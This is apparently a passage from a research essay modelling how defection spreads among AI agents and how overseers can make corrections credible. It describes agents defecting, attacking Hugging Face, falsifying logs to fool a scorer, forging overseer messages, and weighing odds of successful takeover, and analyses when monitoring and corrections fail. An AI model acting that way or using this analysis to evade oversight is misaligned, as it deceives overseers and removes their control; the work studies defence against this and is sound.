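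The thresholds also assume that agents discount copied choices. If an agent instead counts ten defections as ten independent pieces of evidence, as people prone to redundancy neglect would, its own contrary evidence makes it stop only if *f* is below 1 in 512.

### Cheap talk and facts that systems can check

The value of *f* depends on what the overseers want. Game theorists use the term cheap talk for talk that binds nobody and doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a sender who knows something and a receiver who then chooses an action that affects them both. They found that, under standard assumptions, the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

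For example, suppose that a risk is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and that only the overseers know it. An AI system wants its level of caution to match the risk, and the overseers want it to be 0.1 more cautious than that. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the system's caution and the level that side wants. If the system believed exact reports, the overseers would add 0.1 to every one, so exact reports are not credible. But the overseers can credibly say whether the risk is above or below 0.3. A system that hears "below" chooses a caution of 0.15, and one that hears "above" chooses 0.65. When the risk is exactly 0.3, the overseers want 0.4, which is equally far from both. They prefer 0.15 when the risk is lower and 0.65 when it is higher, so they have no reason to misreport. If they want the system to be at least 0.25 more cautious than it would choose to be,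 they cannot credibly report even which of two ranges the risk falls in.

According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a sender can reveal everything when both sides want the same thing, but when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, talking leaves both as well off as "babbling", in which the messages are unrelated to the truth. The same problem can arise even if overseers and AI systems are not complete opponents. If the overseers benefit from obedience whether or not defection is right, and can say anything without penalty, they will say "stop" in both cases, so *f* is 1.

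A conversation may do better than an announcement. *Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) shows that long exchanges can achieve more than a single message, even when one side is strictly better informed. Letting a system question its overseers might therefore help if it shares some of their interests. It would not help if their interests are completely opposed, because either side can keep the result at what it would be without conversation. The system can ignore the overseers, and the overseers can send messages that carry no information.

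The alternative is to offer evidence that the system can verify. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and, at the other, models in which people can withhold information but cannot lie about it. For an AI agent, this evidence might be a test that the agent can run on the monitoring itself, or a record whose origin it can check. If such evidence could not exist when defection is right, *f* is zero and the cascade reverses at once.

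When overseers usually prove what they say, telling agents to stop without giving proof may strengthen a cascade, because the missing proof is evidence that defection is right. Suppose that when defection is a mistake, overseers have proof of this 60% of the time and always show it. If they show none, the odds that defection is right rise from 2.5:1 to 6.25:1.

Between the two ends of the continuum, a developer can lie but risks a penalty. If a false statement would save it $10 million and has a 25% chance of being exposed, the penalty must exceed $40 million to deter it. Audits and whistleblower protections help by raising the chance of exposure. But almost no penalty is large enough if the developer believes that a lie would prevent a catastrophe, so its reputation for honesty is least reassuring in those high-stakes cases.

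### Making developers believable to AI systems

AI systems have particular reasons to distrust people, as Lukas Finnveden explained in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* (2025). People control what a system remembers and perceives, and researchers regularly test systems with invented scenarios. Finnveden focused mainly on deals, such as paying a system to reveal that its goals differ from its developer's. He proposed that developers never deceive systems about situations where the developers might want such a deal. They would also choose a piece of text as an "honesty string" and never lie to a system in a context that contained it, except in the documents used for its initial training. They would compensate any system harmed by helping people, especially if someone had deceived it.

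The rule about deals would not make most corrections believable. Finnveden accepts that developers may mislead systems about the safety measures around them, because this makes the measures harder to defeat. That exception includes whether monitoring would catch a defector, so a system that knows the policy has good reason to doubt an ordinary message that defection will fail. The honesty string could remove this doubt, since it covers any subject.

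The research group Forethought worked these ideas into a sample policy for an imaginary AI company in *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026), which it describes as a rough note. Only designated administrators could put text between honesty tags, and they would do so rarely. The company would filter the tags out of everyone else's messages and train its models to tell the real tags from similar text. It would log every known use, and a compliance officer would publish a quarterly report. The company could still test some models with false statements between the tags, but only models it had trained not to trust the tags.

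Both proposals rely on publicity to convince future systems that the promise is real. People discuss public commitments online, and that discussion later enters the models' training data. Finnveden suggests that a discerning model might recognise years of genuine discussion as too hard to fake. This is plausible but untested, and developers would have to make the commitment long before they need it.

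Compensation works by changing payoffs, so it can help even if it doesn't persuade the system that defection is a mistake. Suppose the right choice earns a prize, and the overseers promise an agent a share of it if the agent cooperates and defection turns out to have been right. An agent with contrary evidence is 56% sure that it should defect, and it cooperates if it expects to recover more than a fifth of the prize. An agent whose evidence favours defection needs more than four fifths. If the agents think the promise has only a 50% chance of being kept, the overseers have to promise twice as much, which for the second agent is more than the whole prize. Finnveden expected deals to do little against a system that was very likely to succeed in taking over, because no company could offer enough.

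Invented tests give agents reason to doubt other systems' defections as well as overseers' statements. If an agent sees two others defect but thinks there is a 50% chance that a researcher staged the scene, the defections raise the odds that defection is right only to 14 to 11. The agent's own contrary evidence is then enough to keep it cooperating. Overseers who promised never to stage defections would become more credible but would lose this protection.

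Another approach is to train systems to stop when told, whatever they believe about the benefits of continuing. The constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models asks Claude to comply with genuine requests from the company to pause, to express any disagreement without resisting, and not to join other AI systems, including copies of itself, in unsafe behaviour. If the training succeeds, "stop" works as an instruction even when it conveys no information and *f* is 1. The system still has to know who sent the instruction, and the constitution tells Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. It says only that the company hopes to find ways to help Claude "trust us when it counts".

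### Different goals and a crowd's pull

A system may defect because its goals differ from its overseers', without any mistaken belief. Information can still influence such a system, because its decision will usually depend on whether it expects defection to succeed. Christiano's influence-seekers, for example, behave well until the prospects change. But a correction has to lower the system's estimate of success by enough to change its decision. Suppose that, compared with cooperating, successful defection is worth 10 to a system and failed defection is worth −1. The system defects whenever it thinks the chance of success is above about 9%, so a believable statement that lowered its estimate from 71% to 20% would not stop it.

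If the system would lose 5 by failing, it would need a chance of success above 33%, and the same statement would be enough. Overseers could increase that loss by making the penalty harsher or by giving systems that cooperate a better life. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of models it has deployed, except in extreme cases. A system that expects its weights to be kept has more to lose from a failed defection than one that expects deletion either way, provided it values being preserved and thinks defection would put that at risk.

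Defection may also become more rewarding as more systems defect, as conformity did in the earlier example with a growing bonus. Suppose each of a hundred systems expects 80 to defect, and the percentage chance of success equals the number that do. If the gain from success equals the loss from failure, each system defects when the chance is above 50%. News of better monitoring that cuts every chance of success by a fifth lowers it from 80% to 64%, so they still defect. But if the systems all hear the news together and each then expects only 40 to defect, the chance falls to 32% and they all stop. A correction therefore needs to be public, so that each system knows the others have heard it. However, publicly announcing that dozens of systems have already defected can raise the number that others expect to defect.

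AI systems may even follow a majority without making any inference or gaining anything by it. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated the spread of opinions with nine language models and a hundred pairs of opposing opinions. A tendency to follow the majority and a built-in bias towards certain positions governed what each agent did. Groups of agents individually aligned with human values could settle into stable misaligned states.

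Suppose agents prefer to cooperate but defect whenever more than 60% of the others do. If everyone is defecting and a correction briefly persuades 30% to stop, the remaining 70% soon draw them back. If it persuades half, everyone ends up cooperating. A correction therefore has no lasting effect here unless it persuades enough agents at once, whereas in an informational cascade, changing even one agent's choice gives later agents new evidence.

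### Copies that share the same evidence

Each player in the urn game gets a separate draw, but a hundred copies of one model may all misread a situation in the same way. In the extreme case, they share a single piece of evidence with two-thirds accuracy. If it favours defection, every copy puts the odds on defection at 2 to 1 and defects, whether or not it can see the others. A "stop" message with an *f* below 0.5 then changes every copy's choice, while one with a higher *f* changes none. The message can't break the cascade in the usual sense, because the copies have no varied private evidence to fall back on. For the same reason, none of them can notice if the correction is wrong, so it has to be right.

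Real copies differ in their tasks and in what they have read, so they are somewhere between this case and the urn game. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* concludes that misalignment can be highly correlated across instances of a model. It therefore recommends that monitors always be different models from the agents they monitor, ideally from different families. Different models are more likely to have evidence that the group lacks.

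The Cooperative AI Foundation counts spread from agent to agent as one of two main ways a large group might suddenly turn. It also cites a study of such spread by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found the risks easy to mitigate at present. A shared origin may also help overseers. Finnveden wants developers to be able to credibly tell a model, among other things, that another copy of it has already agreed to a deal. A copy with the same goals might take that as a good reason to agree as well, so overseers could spread cooperation in the same way that a cascade spreads defection.

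### Late and forged corrections

In the 1992 theory, delay doesn't make a cascade harder to break, though laboratory players became harder to sway as a run grew longer. Either way, delay matters because of the damage done before the correction arrives. If 10 agents have defected and the number doubles every ten minutes, there will be 640 defectors by the time a correction that takes an hour to write is ready, and about 41,000 if it takes two hours. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, spread to most agents on the message board within hours.

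Overseers can stop the agents first and explain later. A pause that cuts off the agents' access to computers and to one another needs no one's agreement. It can also be triggered automatically, for instance when several agents break the same rule within a few minutes. Information would then help overseers decide which agents to restart, and help the restarted agents avoid reaching the same conclusion. However, false alarms would interrupt useful work. For some of the failures that Christiano describes, a pause would come too late or be impossible, because military or government institutions might already depend on the systems and no longer obey orders.

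Forgery is a problem even if overseers are honest. Suppose they say "stop" in only 10% of the cases in which defection is right, but someone else forges the message in 30% of the rest. Agents can't tell forged messages from real ones, so *f* rises from 0.1 to 0.37, and a statement that would have reversed the cascade at once now only breaks it. A defecting system could also forge a message saying the overseers have approved its actions.

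A developer could defend against forged statements by signing its own with a secret key and publishing the matching public key. But Finnveden knew of no scheme that a language model could check without external software, which an attacker could tamper with. He judged that filtering other people's messages to remove an honesty string that contains no secret would be about as easy as protecting that software.

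Filtering assumes that the agents have not taken over the channel. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face incident had learned to replace the commands recorded in their logs with different ones, and had done so in parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined. Those were small-scale attempts to fool an automated scorer, but systems with the same skills might forge a correction or block a real one. Overseers would therefore need to set up a channel beforehand that does not run through software the agents can change.

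### Cooperation can be fragile too

The same arithmetic applies to cooperation. If AI systems cooperate only because they have seen others cooperate, the public odds in favour of cooperation may be no better than 5 to 2. One visible, unpunished defection could then be enough to make a system defect if its own evidence favours defection, and its choice would give the next system further evidence.

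Overseers can make cooperation more robust by supplying public evidence for it before anyone defects. Each independent confirmation that is as accurate as one system's own evidence doubles the odds that cooperating is the better choice. After three confirmations, the odds are 20 to 1, and a system whose own evidence favors defection would need four contrary public signals of the same accuracy to defect, instead of one. Overseers could provide such confirmations by repeatedly testing monitoring and showing that it catches defectors, if the systems believed that the overseers also reported the failures.

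Corrections can spread the news they are meant to counter. Suppose one group of agents is in a defection cascade, and another, with separate evidence, is in a cooperation cascade and has not heard of the first. If overseers tell both groups that some agents have defected and that this was a mistake, the second group learns of evidence for defection that exactly cancels its own evidence for cooperation, leaving it with only the overseers' word. If *f* is 0.5, the second group's odds on cooperation fall from 5:2 to 2:1. The correction weakens cooperation in that group whenever *f* is above 0.4. Overseers who are not well trusted may therefore do better to correct only the agents that have already seen the defection.

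Honest information may also favour defection. A company with weak monitoring can't stop defection from spreading by describing that monitoring accurately. The agents attacked Hugging Face because of a false belief about the scorer. Correcting that belief might have removed their reason to attack, but they would also have learned that they could cheat and pass. In such cases overseers have to fix the weakness or restrict what the agents can do.

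### How to tell which kind of spread is under way

Overseers can't tell from a count of defectors why they defected. But they can restart an AI agent from a saved point and change one thing it sees, which researchers can't do with farmers or doctors. To do this, they need the agent's full context at the moment it chose. The draft policy from Forethought would have companies keep that context for situations in which they deceive a model, but overseers would have to keep it much more widely.

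| Change made in the rerun | If agents learn from one another | If agents gain by acting together | If agents share an error or a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the others' choices | less defection | less defection | no change |
| Show the choices but remove any benefit from acting together | defection still spreads | defection stops spreading | no change |
| Show that most earlier defectors only copied | less defection | little change | no change |

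A test that hides other agents' choices must leave everything else in place. On the Hugging Face message board, agents could see that others had joined the attack, but they also found stolen credentials and working tools there. A rerun without the board would remove the means of attack along with the example, so a drop in defection would be little evidence about whether agents had joined because of what they inferred from others' choices.

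If overseers reveal that earlier defectors were copying and defection falls, the agents were treating earlier choices as evidence. If defection doesn't fall, the test is inconclusive. The agents may still have been treating those choices as evidence but failing to discount the copies, as people did in the laboratory, or they may be following the majority for its own sake, like the agents in the simulations by De Marzo and colleagues. Overseers could separate these cases by asking each agent to estimate the chance that defection is right, since the estimate should rise with the number of defectors only if the agent counts their choices as evidence.

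An agent's written reasoning offers further clues. METR noted that agents keen to falsify the record of their actions showed little interest in falsifying their reasoning, so the reasoning may be more reliable than the record. But agents often give several reasons for one choice, and only comparing reruns shows which of them affected it. If 90% of reruns end in defection when the others' choices are visible and 60% when they are hidden, 50 reruns of each are enough to show that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance in that one saved situation. Repeating the comparison from many agents' saved points would show whether the result holds for the group.

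Overseers won't have time for reruns while defection is spreading fast, so they would need to do them in advance, on groups with the same mix of models, tasks and means of communication as the ones they deploy. They would also need to test the correction in those reruns, including in cases where defection is the better choice for the agent. Otherwise they could not distinguish an agent that weighs evidence from one that stops defecting after any message presented as coming from its overseers.
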